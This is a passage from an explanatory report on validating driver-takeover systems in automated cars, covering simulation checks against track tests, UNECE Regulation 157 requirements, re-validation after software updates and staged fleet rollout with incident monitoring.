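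Developers validate a simulation by using it to predict the results of physical tests, then comparing the two. If it predicts that 5% of drivers will need more than eight seconds to take over, about 10 out of 200 real drivers should need that long. If 18 do, the simulation is probably too optimistic, since a true rate of 5% would give 18 or more only about 1% of the time. This comparison works for common events but can't directly confirm a predicted failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so developers have to check the causes of rare failures, such as sleep, glare or a blocked camera, one by one.

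Once validated, a simulation can save a great deal of work. It can run thousands of handovers in rare weather and weight the results by how often that weather occurs. It can also repeat situations too dangerous to stage with people.

Regulation 157 lets manufacturers use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track, if they show how well its results match physical tests. Simulation can't replace the required track and road tests. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the UN's newer rules also require manufacturers to show that their track and road tests are credible.

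### Updates and monitoring after release

A software update can make earlier evidence out of date. The 30,000 handovers come from the old version, and a new one may request takeovers at different moments or from drivers in different situations. Under Regulation 157, a software change that alters the function requires a new identification, and the authority must further assess changes to the sensors or their mounting positions. China has a separate mandatory standard for software updates.

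Some of the evidence remains valid after an update. If only a threshold changes, the sensor comparisons still hold, and engineers can replay old recordings through both versions to find the cases where the decisions differ. Suppose these cases make up 1% of handovers. To show that they add no more than 1 failure per 10,000 handovers overall, engineers have to show that fewer than 1% of them fail, which takes 300 new failure-free trials of such cases. But if the update retrains the object-recognition software, decisions could change in any situation. Engineers then have to replay the raw camera and radar data, because the old risk scores came from the old software.

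If a car varied its own membership curves, as Narayanan suggests it could, every adjustment would be a small update, and each car could end up with a different rule. Regulation 157 requires manufacturers to document how a system that keeps learning processes its data, but documentation doesn't restore the evidence lost when the rule changes. It would be safer for the car to collect data and for the manufacturer to test one revised set of curves before sending it to the whole fleet.

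Cars on the road supply evidence quickly. If 100,000 cars each make two handovers a day, they complete 30,000 handovers in under four hours. But if 1 in 10,000 handovers fails, 20 would fail every day. A manufacturer can limit this harm by starting with 1,000 cars, which would take 15 days to complete 30,000 handovers, and adding more only if the results are good.

Under Regulation 157, manufacturers must monitor safety-relevant incidents, report critical ones to the authority and correct problems in cars already sold. Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of successful handovers. Investigators also need data from the moments before each failure. SHEITC's rules require some of the driving data to cover the 90 seconds before a crash and the 30 seconds after it, which is long enough to include a ten-second takeover request and what the driver was doing when it came.
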